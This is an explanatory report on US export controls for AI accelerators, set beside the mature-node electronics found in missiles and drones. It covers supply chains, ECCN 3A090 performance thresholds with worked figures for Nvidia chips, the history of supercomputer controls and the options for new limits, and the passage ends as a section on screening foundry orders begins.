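# Export controls on AI chips when the same factories supply weapons electronics

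## The chips, the factories that make them and the law on exporting them

Export controls on AI chips require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and customers. The United States introduced its general rules in October 2022, mainly against China. They mainly target training accelerators, which are data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 or B300 that companies install by the thousand to build and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the aim is to preserve a US lead in advanced chips and to slow China's progress in computing, including for defence and intelligence.

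Electronics for weapons come from the same industry as AI chips. A cruise missile or an attack drone carries many small electronic parts, a large share of them ordinary commercial goods. Some of the companies behind those parts, and many of the tools in their factories, also serve the AI business. AI chips and missile parts are not usually made on the same production line. If they were, a government could hardly restrict one without affecting the other. The overlaps lie mostly in the companies, the tools and the civilian market, and each of those calls for a different kind of control.

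### From a chip design to a data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factory. *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual filing for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, describes a "fabless" strategy in which outside suppliers carry out every phase of manufacturing. Nvidia's engineers design the chips, using specialised software to lay out the circuits. One of these chips, the H100, has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

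The finished design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung of South Korea as its foundries. TSMC, which makes the H100, first turns the design file into a set of photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit. Silicon wafers then spend several months on a fabrication line, where machines repeatedly deposit material, print a pattern and etch away the surplus.

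Each generation of chip manufacturing technology, called a process node, is named in nanometres (nm). The figure once measured part of a transistor but is now only a label, though a smaller number still means a newer process and more transistors in the same area. Nodes of about 16/14 nm and below count as advanced, and older ones as mature. The H100 uses a TSMC process from the 5 nm generation. A chip design fits only one process, so moving it to another foundry, or even to another node at the same foundry, means redoing much of the engineering and paying for new masks.

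An accelerator chip is of little use without fast memory close by. A packaging technique called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) mounts the chip next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Other chip designers may hire an OSAT, an outside company that packages and tests chips after the foundry makes them.

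*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways that data-centre operators buy AI chips. Some buy from Nvidia directly. Others buy complete machines from server builders such as Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. There are only a few major distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are many small resellers around the world. A chip may therefore change hands several times between the factory and the data centre, and its designer may know little about the final buyer.

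### The electronics inside a missile or drone

A guided weapon needs electronics to determine its position, calculate how to steer, move its control surfaces and regulate its power. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) lists ordinary electronic parts recovered from these weapons: semiconductors, amplifiers, antennas, programmable logic chips, inertial sensors, satellite-navigation modules, microprocessors and voltage regulators. The table shows the main types, with the process node typical of each. These nodes were not measured from wreckage, because field investigators record a part's maker's marks and production date but not the process that made it.

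| Component | Job in the weapon | Typical process node |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic chip (FPGA), whose circuits an engineer configures after manufacture | Processes radio, radar or camera signals | 90 to 28 nm for older families still on sale; 16 nm and below for the newest |
| Microcontroller, a small self-contained computer | Runs the autopilot and drives the control surfaces | About 180 to 40 nm |
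| Satellite-navigation receiver | Calculates position from GPS or similar signals | About 90 to 28 nm, with some newer designs finer |
| Inertial sensor | Measures acceleration and rotation, so that the weapon can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals | Tiny mechanical structures, with a mature-node chip to read them |
| Voltage converter | Supplies each circuit with the voltage it needs | 130 nm and older |
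| Edge module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin | Runs a trained AI model, for example to recognise a target on camera | 8 nm for the Orin |

Apart from the last row and the newest programmable logic, these parts use mature technology, mainly for technical and commercial reasons rather than because of sanctions or poverty. The very small transistors of an advanced process cannot handle the voltages that a power converter must switch. Microcontrollers need built-in permanent memory, which is hard to combine with logic at the finest nodes. Industrial customers also want the same part to stay on sale for ten years or more. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes the processors in Russian weapons as generic, low-to-mid-range products that also go into many civilian goods.

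The supply chain for these parts is longer and less tightly controlled than the one for accelerators. Some suppliers, such as Texas Instruments and Infineon, run their own factories. Others, such as Monolithic Power Systems, design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Nearly all sell through distributors, which sell to smaller distributors, online shops and trading firms. One European manufacturer, whose relay was found in a North Korean missile, told the investigators cited by Hayes that it could not track the part because it sells through several distribution partners and has no view of later sales, including those online. It also mass-produces the relay without serial numbers, whereas an H100 has one that an inspector can look for.

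### Four meanings of shared production

People who say that AI chips and weapons electronics share production may mean that the two come from the same foundry company, use the same process node, are made with the same kinds of tool or, in the most extreme case, are the same finished component. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

The same company often supplies both AI hardware and ordinary electronics. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced products and also makes chips on much older processes for designers of everyday electronics. Samsung and Micron sell high-bandwidth memory for accelerators alongside ordinary memory chips. It is hard to say how much of this older output ends up in weapons. The recovered parts in Hayes's study bear the marks of companies with headquarters in at least 24 countries or territories, but Hayes warns that the mark often identifies only the designer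 and that some parts are counterfeit. CEPA also suggests that contract factories may run unrecorded extra batches and leak them to the grey market, though it documents no particular case. A shared company is one place to ask about both kinds of chip, because a foundry knows who placed each order and what the design looks like. But the products are not tied together, and TSMC can refuse to make an accelerator for a suspicious customer while producing 40 nm microcontrollers as before.

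AI chips and weapons chips much more rarely share a process node, which they must do to be made on the same line. Foundries run many customers' wafers through the same machines, with separate masks for each design. But the H100 shares its line with chips for phones, laptops and other servers. A missile's microcontroller, if a foundry made it at all, came from an older line that also made parts for cars and washing machines. Neither Hayes nor CEPA identifies a fabrication line that has made both training accelerators and the usual munition parts.

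The exceptions include the newest programmable logic chips, which use advanced nodes and in some cases come from TSMC, and the Jetson Orin. Samsung makes the Orin's processor on an 8 nm process, while TSMC makes the H100 on a newer one, so the AI computer aboard a drone and the accelerator that trained its model come from different companies' factories. Their designs have more in common. Nvidia describes a single underlying architecture and a common software base, CUDA, across all its markets, which lets a developer train a model in a data centre and then run it on a small module. Designers of edge modules will presumably keep moving to finer nodes, so the separation in manufacturing could narrow.

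The overlap is strongest in manufacturing tools. A factory can often use the same model of etching or deposition machine for old and new chips, whereas a mask set is tied to one node. The Congressional Research Service uses the term "node-agnostic" for tools that serve both legacy and advanced production, a class that BIS added to its controls in December 2024. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, are an exception because they have no sensible use in a mature factory. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet, covers a wide range of nodes and can reach advanced ones with repeated exposures. A Chinese factory can therefore truthfully say it is ordering a machine for mature chips and later use it to make accelerators. At SMIC, China's largest foundry, physical connections between factories mean that even the building a tool is in does not reliably show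 what the tool is for.

Weapons and civilian goods commonly share finished components. The voltage converter in a drone has the same part number as the one in a factory robot, and often comes from the same batch. Weapons and AI data centres share almost no finished components. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and works in a rack with industrial cooling, and it is not used in missiles. Edge modules come closest to being an exception, since the same small computer can guide a delivery robot or an attack drone, but they are not training accelerators and have far less computing power.

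Even a well-enforced rule on training accelerators does little to keep microcontrollers from a missile factory. An embargo on microcontrollers would affect makers of cars and appliances first, and would barely slow the training of an AI model. Only a restriction on chipmaking tools is likely to limit the supply of both kinds of chip.

### How US export law works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Weapons and parts specially designed for them mostly fall under separate State Department rules. Under the BIS regulations, an export can need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. These criteria apply both to a crate of H100s for a cloud company in Shanghai and to a reel of ordinary voltage converters for a wholesaler in Hong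 Kong.

An exporter first classifies the product using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains and on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A chip belongs in 3A090 if its computing power, in some cases relative to its area, passes a set threshold, which the H100 easily does. The H100's ECCN and the Chinese destination are together enough to require a licence. Who the cloud company is and what it plans to do with the chips affect whether BIS grants the licence, but the exporter has to apply whoever the customer is.

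The voltage converters will usually be EAR99, the residual class for goods that are subject to the regulations but are not on the list. Hayes quotes the official description, "low-technology consumer goods", and reports that some of the US-made electronics recovered in Ukraine belong to this class. The class is enormous, and exporters can ship EAR99 goods to most of the world without a license. In practice, the government restricts only a small percentage of US technology exports to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a shorter briefing with the same main title as its semiconductor report.

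EAR99 goods still need a licence if the destination, the recipient or the use is restricted. Some destinations face near-total restrictions. Others belong to country groups that trigger particular rules. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China and Russia, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China for these purposes.

BIS controls recipients mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exports to a listed organisation can require a licence even when the same goods could otherwise be sent without one. If the Hong Kong wholesaler is on the list, the reel of converters may need a licence. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a business that the Chinese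 telecommunications company Huawei sold to a state-backed consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed buying technology from US firms.

End-use rules, or "catch-all" controls, prohibit unlicensed exports for certain weapons and military uses, whatever the item's classification, if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. Under US law, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts. But Nvidia or a server builder is not responsible for what a reseller later does unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods, that is, to send them to an unauthorised user, use or place. The foreign reseller remains liable under US law but can be hard to catch, since investigators may need a foreign government's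 help even to see the company's books.

This is a fairly weak defence for voltage converters, because the exporter has a plausible buyer, the product has many civilian uses, and its classification gives no cause for concern. For H100s, the law puts the burden on the seller, who must obtain permission before exporting them.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which decides under a published policy for that type of case. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. BIS has stated that a presumption of denial still leaves room to approve individual applications. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if the transaction meets set conditions.

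These controls would miss most AI chips if they applied only to goods that leave the United States. TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and a chip can travel from there to a Chinese buyer without touching US soil. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to US controls if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product, and if it also meets conditions about the type of item, its destination or the parties to the sale. American equipment is so widespread in advanced chip factories that their chips seldom fail the first test. BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, to advanced computing in October 2022 and to chipmaking tools in December 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the latest rewrite of the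 controls keeps the advanced computing version of the rule worldwide in scope. US jurisdiction over a Taiwanese factory depends on the factory's continued need for American tools and on some cooperation from the government in Taipei.

### The AI chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia dates the first restrictions on its A100 and H100 chips to August 2022, slightly before the general rules appeared. Since then the controls have been tightened, loosened and tightened again.

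- 7 October 2022: BIS announces the first general rule, which *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, presents as a limit on China's ability to buy and make high-end chips.
- January 2023: BIS extends the rule to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS revises the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China.
- October 2024: BIS opens its validated end-user programme, a form of advance approval, to data centres around the world.
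- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking tools.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, along with new due-diligence rules that bear on foundries.
- April 2025: the government requires a licence for the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
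- August 2025: the government licenses some H20 sales to China.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, a measure that it suspended in November and that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps on hold through 10 January 2027.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a payment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.
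- February 2026: the government grants Nvidia a licence for small quantities of the H200.
- 19 November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, with new licence requirements for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

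## Choosing what to control and setting the threshold

BIS cannot require a licence for a chip until it has described that chip in terms an exporter can check. For computers, governments have usually set a level of computing power above which a machine needs a licence. The United States used this method for supercomputers from the 1980s and now uses it for AI chips, so there is a fair amount of experience of how it goes wrong.

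### A test from the supercomputer era

In 1995, the Commerce Department paid for a study of its supercomputer controls, *Building on the Basics*, in which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that such controls rest on three premises. There must be problems of great security importance that need powerful computers, some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to work on them, and the computers must have features that let a government control them. A control has no purpose if either of the first two premises fails, and no effect if the third fails.

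The premises also give a range for the threshold. The floor is the most powerful computer that a country of concern can get anyway, either by making it or by buying a Western machine that nobody can track. The ceiling is the computing power needed by the least demanding important military application that requires more than the floor. A threshold below the floor burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and a threshold above the ceiling lets the country buy a computer that can run that application. If every important application can run on computers below the floor, no threshold is defensible.

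Goodman and colleagues put the floor for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of operational ones, including defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. That left room for a threshold between the floor and these applications, though they expected the floor to reach 7,500 within two years and to pass 16,000 by the end of the decade.

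They treated controllability as a matter of degree. A machine is harder to control if it is small, old, cheap, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers or already installed in large numbers. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Service visits made supercomputers easier to control, because the engineers who maintained a machine could see where it was and what its owner had added.

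The table compares a training accelerator with an ordinary guidance part on these factors and a few others. The edge module falls between them. Prices are approximate.

| | Training accelerator (H100) | Edge module (Jetson Orin NX) | Guidance part (voltage converter or microcontroller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $25,000 to $40,000 | Several hundred dollars | Cents to a few dollars |
| Volume | Millions of accelerators a year across the industry | Mass-market product for developers and small firms | Millions or more of a single popular part |
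| Makers | A handful, with Nvidia far ahead | Nvidia, plus rivals with similar products | Dozens, in many countries |
| Serial number | Yes, and software can read it | Yes, on the module | Usually only a date or batch code |
| Size | Fits in a suitcase, but normally works in a server weighing over 100 kg | Smaller than a credit card | A few millimetres across |
| Power | Up to 700 watts, plus cooling | About 10 to 40 watts | Very little |
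| Vendor support | Valuable for spare parts, firmware and networking | Mostly free downloads | None needed |
| Resale market | Active, through server dealers | Large, with many resellers | Brokers, surplus dealers and online shops |

The accelerator is much easier to control than the guidance part, but harder to control than a 1980s Cray supercomputer. Its makers sell far more units than any company in the 1995 study thought it could track, and a smuggler can carry one by hand. Clusters are easier to control than the individual chips that exporters ship, because frontier training needs thousands of accelerators in one place, with fast networking and a large power supply. According to Ansari, governments find computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms because training takes physical infrastructure that is hard to hide, sellers can withhold the chips, and officials can count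 the operations. But Ansari also points out that the export rules rely on some abilities they do not provide, such as checking how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and preventing buyers from combining many weaker chips.

A missile cannot fly without its guidance part, but civilian goods contain the identical part, so no performance threshold can separate military from civilian uses.

For accelerators, the security premise is harder to pin down than the controls' supporters tend to admit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that started the controls, cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian technology into defence. That policy is a reason to worry about Chinese computing in general, but it doesn't establish where to set a threshold. A missile-defence computer needs a minimum speed because it has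 to finish before the missile arrives, whereas a developer training an AI model on slower chips can use more of them or wait longer. The case for a threshold on AI chips is therefore mostly that it makes large-scale computing more expensive and delays it. Goodman and colleagues accepted that as a legitimate aim, provided that the extra cost to the buyer is substantial.

### Supercomputers, a games console and grinding machines

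The supercomputer threshold had to keep rising. Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan at first controlled the ten or so fastest machines by name. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a general definition with a limit of 160 million calculations per second, the theoretical peak of the mid-1970s Cray-1. The two countries settled on 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops) in 1991 and agreed to raise the limit to 1,500 Mtops at the end of 1993. The United States raised its main limit for countries such as China and Russia to 85,000 Mtops in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

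Ordinary computers improved until the law classed some workstations as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds obsolete. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, and complained that the government put reviews off until industry pressure became too great.

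Buyers could also combine weaker processors. India's weather bureau had a Cray, but safeguards kept other scientists away from it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian engineers built the Param 8600, introduced in 1992, which used 64 processors and relied on commercially available Western chips. Goodman and colleagues still thought some computing could be controlled. Ordinary networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside a supercomputer, so clusters did well on jobs that split into independent pieces but badly on many others, including weather prediction.

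Goodman and colleagues still found few cases of covert acquisition during the Cold War and thought the supercomputer controls had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Problems arose later, when the floor rose and the government still had not established the ceiling. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not identified the performance levels at which particular countries could use these computers for military purposes. In the same year, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up to the 1995 study, judged the controls still viable but much weaker. The difficulty was finding applications that met all three premises at once.

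In the spring of 2000, Japan's Trade Ministry applied a weapons-related export control to a mass-market product, Sony's new PlayStation 2, because the console's ability to process images quickly resembled that of a missile-guidance system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, exporters needed a licence for more than $472 worth of such goods. The console cost $376, so a traveller could take only one out of Japan without a licence. Sony had already sold 1.4 million in Japan since March.

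The ministry relaxed the procedure within days of the press reports. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes the trade minister as saying the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". The technical worry had some basis, because a camera-guided weapon needs fast image processing, which an edge module now provides in some drones. But the console failed almost every part of the controllability test, and Japan could not have kept it from a determined buyer without applying arms-export checks to tourists.

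Reports emerged a few months later that Iraq had bought about 4,000 of the consoles to build a supercomputer. In The Japan Times' *The dangers that lie ahead* (2001), experts replied that PlayStations could not work in parallel, and Sony doubted that anyone could have bought so many. In 2003 a supercomputing centre in Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s into a working cluster, which showed that the experts had been too confident about the hardware but did not confirm the Iraqi story.

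The US government understood the military use of the ball-bearing grinders and approved the sale anyway. Precision bearings go into many kinds of machinery, including guidance equipment, and the Soviet armed forces were short of them. In 1961 the United States had revoked licences for the machines that make these bearings. An interagency committee unanimously recommended another refusal in 1972, but the Commerce Department granted the licences four months later.

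GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) describes how the case was reopened. After President Nixon visited Moscow, officials reconsidered it on the ground that the Soviet Union could buy comparable grinders elsewhere. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory that had American and Swiss grinders side by side, and the technician judged them comparable "without reservation". The Defense Department then withdrew its objection. Nobody addressed whether Switzerland could be persuaded not to sell.

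Critics later blamed the sale for making Soviet missiles more accurate, but GAO's account does not establish that. If the Swiss machines were as good and were for sale, an American refusal would have caused the Soviet Union some delay and more expense, but it would not have kept it from getting the bearings. Still, foreign availability depends partly on diplomacy. There were far fewer makers of precision grinders than of bearings, so an agreement among suppliers was at least conceivable, although an attempt to get one through the Western allies' export-control committee had recently failed. An agreement is also conceivable for accelerators now, because a few firms matter, but not for voltage converters.

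### How ECCN 3A090 measures a chip

The present threshold for AI chips uses two quantities. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. A data sheet figure in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for numbers with a decimal point) already includes this doubling, so the reader only has to multiply it by the bit length.

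Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting a different format. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

Exporters must use the figure for dense operations, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia's chips also have a sparse mode, which skips the zeros in a network prepared so that half its values are zero. Marketing material often gives the sparse figure, which is twice as high.

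The second quantity adjusts for the size of the chip:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at about 16/14 nm and below. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding a cheap die with older, planar transistors to the package.

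The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the current limits in October 2023. It replaced the four original criteria with two simpler paragraphs and marked nine other classification entries so that equivalent chips in those categories would also be controlled (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
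| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The strictest rules apply to chips in paragraph .a. An exporter can notify BIS and use a licence exception for some of the weaker chips in paragraph .b.

Both paragraphs of 3A090 exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. A games card with a TPP of 4,000 therefore falls outside the entry at any density, whereas a data-centre chip with the same score may be covered, depending on its density. A games card at or above 4,800 is covered, though it may be eligible for the notification route. The exclusion helps BIS avoid controlling consumer games hardware, but it depends on what the seller intends and advertises, and a buyer can still put games cards into a server.

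### The sums for three Nvidia chips

Nvidia's data sheet lists the most powerful version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second with sparsity, which is equivalent to 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit rate is half as large, so multiplying it by 16 gives the same TPP. The die measures 814 mm², so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

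The H20 is a slower version of the same chip. The specifications Nvidia gave customers list 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 2,368. With the same 814 mm² of silicon, its performance density is about 2.9.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* lists the Jetson Orin NX at up to 157 TOPS. That is Nvidia's figure for sparse 8-bit operations in the fastest mode of the 16 GB version. The dense figure is about 78.5 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 628.

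| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Performance density | Result under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | In 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside |
| Jetson Orin NX | 78.5 | 628 | Irrelevant | Outside |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the level that puts any chip in paragraph .a. The Orin NX's TPP is below 1,600, where the lowest limits start, even using the sparse figure, which gives 1,256, so the chip would be uncontrolled even without the data-centre exclusion. Nvidia's H20 is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is below 3.2, so the other limit doesn't apply either.

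The next generation of edge modules is closer to being controlled. Nvidia lists its Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, at 517 trillion dense 8-bit operations, which gives a TPP of about 4,136. Current printing equipment limits a single die to about 858 mm², so a one-die chip with that TPP has a density of at least 4.8. Thor would fall under 3A090 if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Only the exclusion keeps it out, and the exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800. One more doubling of performance would take an edge module past that limit.

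### Chips designed to fit beneath the limits

Nvidia has designed chips around each version of the rule. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 2022 version applied to a chip only if it had both a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a data-transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The second condition was presumably meant to single out chips suited to large clusters, where thousands of processors constantly exchange results.

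The A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS had evidently set the threshold just low enough to cover it. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the chip as the A800. It did the same with the H100, whose links run at 900 GB/s, to make the H800. Both modified chips kept their full AI arithmetic performance. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China and that they performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work. Link speed was a poor measure on its own, because engineers can often arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data or exchange it while they calculate.

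In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. It added performance density to close another obvious loophole, in which a buyer assembles a supercomputer from many small chips that are each below the limit, as in the Param 8600 but with better networking. The density limit also covered the L4, a small, modest data-centre card, which surprised Patel and colleagues. The L4 performs about 242 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second on a die of roughly 294 mm², so its TPP is only about 1,940, but its density is 6.6.

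Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia could not get around the new rule with another special chip. They wrote that to comply, it would have to go back to the level of the V100, a product from 2017. Their arithmetic was about right, since the V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and the H20, which appeared soon afterwards, has 2,368. But the H20 reads data from memory at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 900 for the V100 and 3,350 for the H100.

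Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text with a language model. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip must read a large part of the model from memory, and it often does relatively little arithmetic with what it reads. In training, the chip uses each value many times, so arithmetic is usually the limit. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power and is a poor choice for training a frontier model, but it can match or beat the H100 at generating text. The 2023 limits included no measure of memory.

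The rules did make the H20 an inefficient way to supply that computing power. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs at least 740 mm² of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2, so Nvidia had to use a die the size of the H100's and disable most of its arithmetic units. Each H20 took up factory capacity that could have gone to a much faster chip. Nvidia had an easier task in the games market. The RTX 4090, its fastest games card at the time, had a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D is outside 3A090 because of the data-centre exclusion.

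In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 by sending Nvidia an individual notice instead of setting a new threshold. Nvidia disclosed that the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The notice closed the gap, but exporters who had not received one could not find the limit in the published entry.

GAO's 1983 report describes a similar mistake, in which the control thresholds again did not measure the feature that mattered. In 1970 the government licensed the sale of five systems for analysing seismic data to the Soviet Union, for use in oil exploration. Reviewers compared the equipment's speed and capacity with the thresholds and found it well within them. They overlooked a new component, the array processor, which was useful for detecting submarines. GAO found that the government did not list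 array processors for more than ten years after their development.

### Other places to draw the line

Memory bandwidth is the most promising addition. The H20 has less than four times the TPP of a Jetson Orin NX, and less TPP than a Jetson Thor. But its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 102 GB/s for the Orin NX and 273 GB/s for Thor. A bandwidth limit could therefore cover the H20 without restricting the chips used in robots, and nobody would have to decide what a chip is marketed for.

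The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses such a measure in its licensing policy. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s are eligible for case-by-case review when exported directly from the United States to China or Macau. This group includes the H200. The limits again fit existing products rather closely. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Independent laboratories must check the declared specifications, so the measure seems practical enough. But the limits affect only how BIS reviews a license application, not which chips need a license.

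A chip should need a licence if it exceeds either the limit for arithmetic, measured by TPP, or the limit for bandwidth. Bandwidth would not work as a replacement for TPP because the rule counts only traffic to DRAM, the separate memory chips around a processor. Some AI chips keep a model's data in memory on the processor itself, so they would score very low. BIS should also not repeat its 2022 error of controlling only chips that exceed both limits, since a designer could then avoid control by reducing either one.

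A designer cannot lower a chip's transistor count by switching parts of it off. The H20, for example, has the same 80 billion transistors as the H100. A foundry can also estimate the count from the design without knowing how fast the customer will run the finished chip, which is why BIS uses it in its presumption about foundry orders. But transistor count would not work as a general threshold. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, so any limit low enough to cover the H100 would also cover expensive laptops.

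The remaining option is to lower the TPP threshold enough to cover edge modules. This is attractive because Ukrainian intelligence has reported a Jetson Orin in the wreckage of a Russian missile. To cover the Orin NX, BIS would have to set the limit at about 600 and abolish the data-centre exclusion. That would also cover the GeForce RTX 4060, a games card that sold for about $300 and has a TPP of roughly 970. The smaller Orin Nano has a TPP of about 265, while Microsoft's minimum for Copilot+ laptops is 40 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 320 at 8 bits. A limit low enough to cover the Orin Nano would therefore put a large share of new laptops on the control list.

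This is well below the floor in Goodman and colleagues' sense. They warned that controls on such products become ineffective, damage the credibility of the whole system and burden an important industry. Nvidia's reply to the missile report supports this warning. HotHardware quotes the company as saying it "cannot track products after they are sold", and used Jetsons are available from many resellers. There are fair arguments for a rule about Jetson modules and risky buyers, since Nvidia is a single supplier, the modules carry serial numbers, and even a leaky control raises the price for a weapons maker. These arguments do not support the lower performance limit, which would treat every comparable laptop the same way. A missile needs only one module, so a higher price will rarely decide whether a factory can build it, whereas a developer who needs 10,000 accelerators pays the premium on every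 one.

A threshold of 4,800 will also go out of date as chips improve. In 2022 it was just below the score of Nvidia's best widely available chip, and the company's B200 now scores about 36,000. For data centres, a fixed limit has become much stricter relative to the best chips, which may be what BIS wants. For consumer products, it creates the problem workstation makers had in the 1990s. Nvidia's RTX 5090 games card is already above the limit, at about 6,700, and the cheaper RTX 5080 scores about 3,600. If the next generation scores at least a third higher, BIS will have to raise the limit for games cards, widen the exclusion or start requiring licences for fairly ordinary cards.

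## Screening orders at the chip factory

The threshold in 3A090 depends on how fast a chip calculates, and a foundry cannot measure that before it has made the chip. An order consists of a layout file, a choice of process, a number of wafers and a delivery address. The customer supplies the performance figure, and a customer who means to evade the controls will give a false one.

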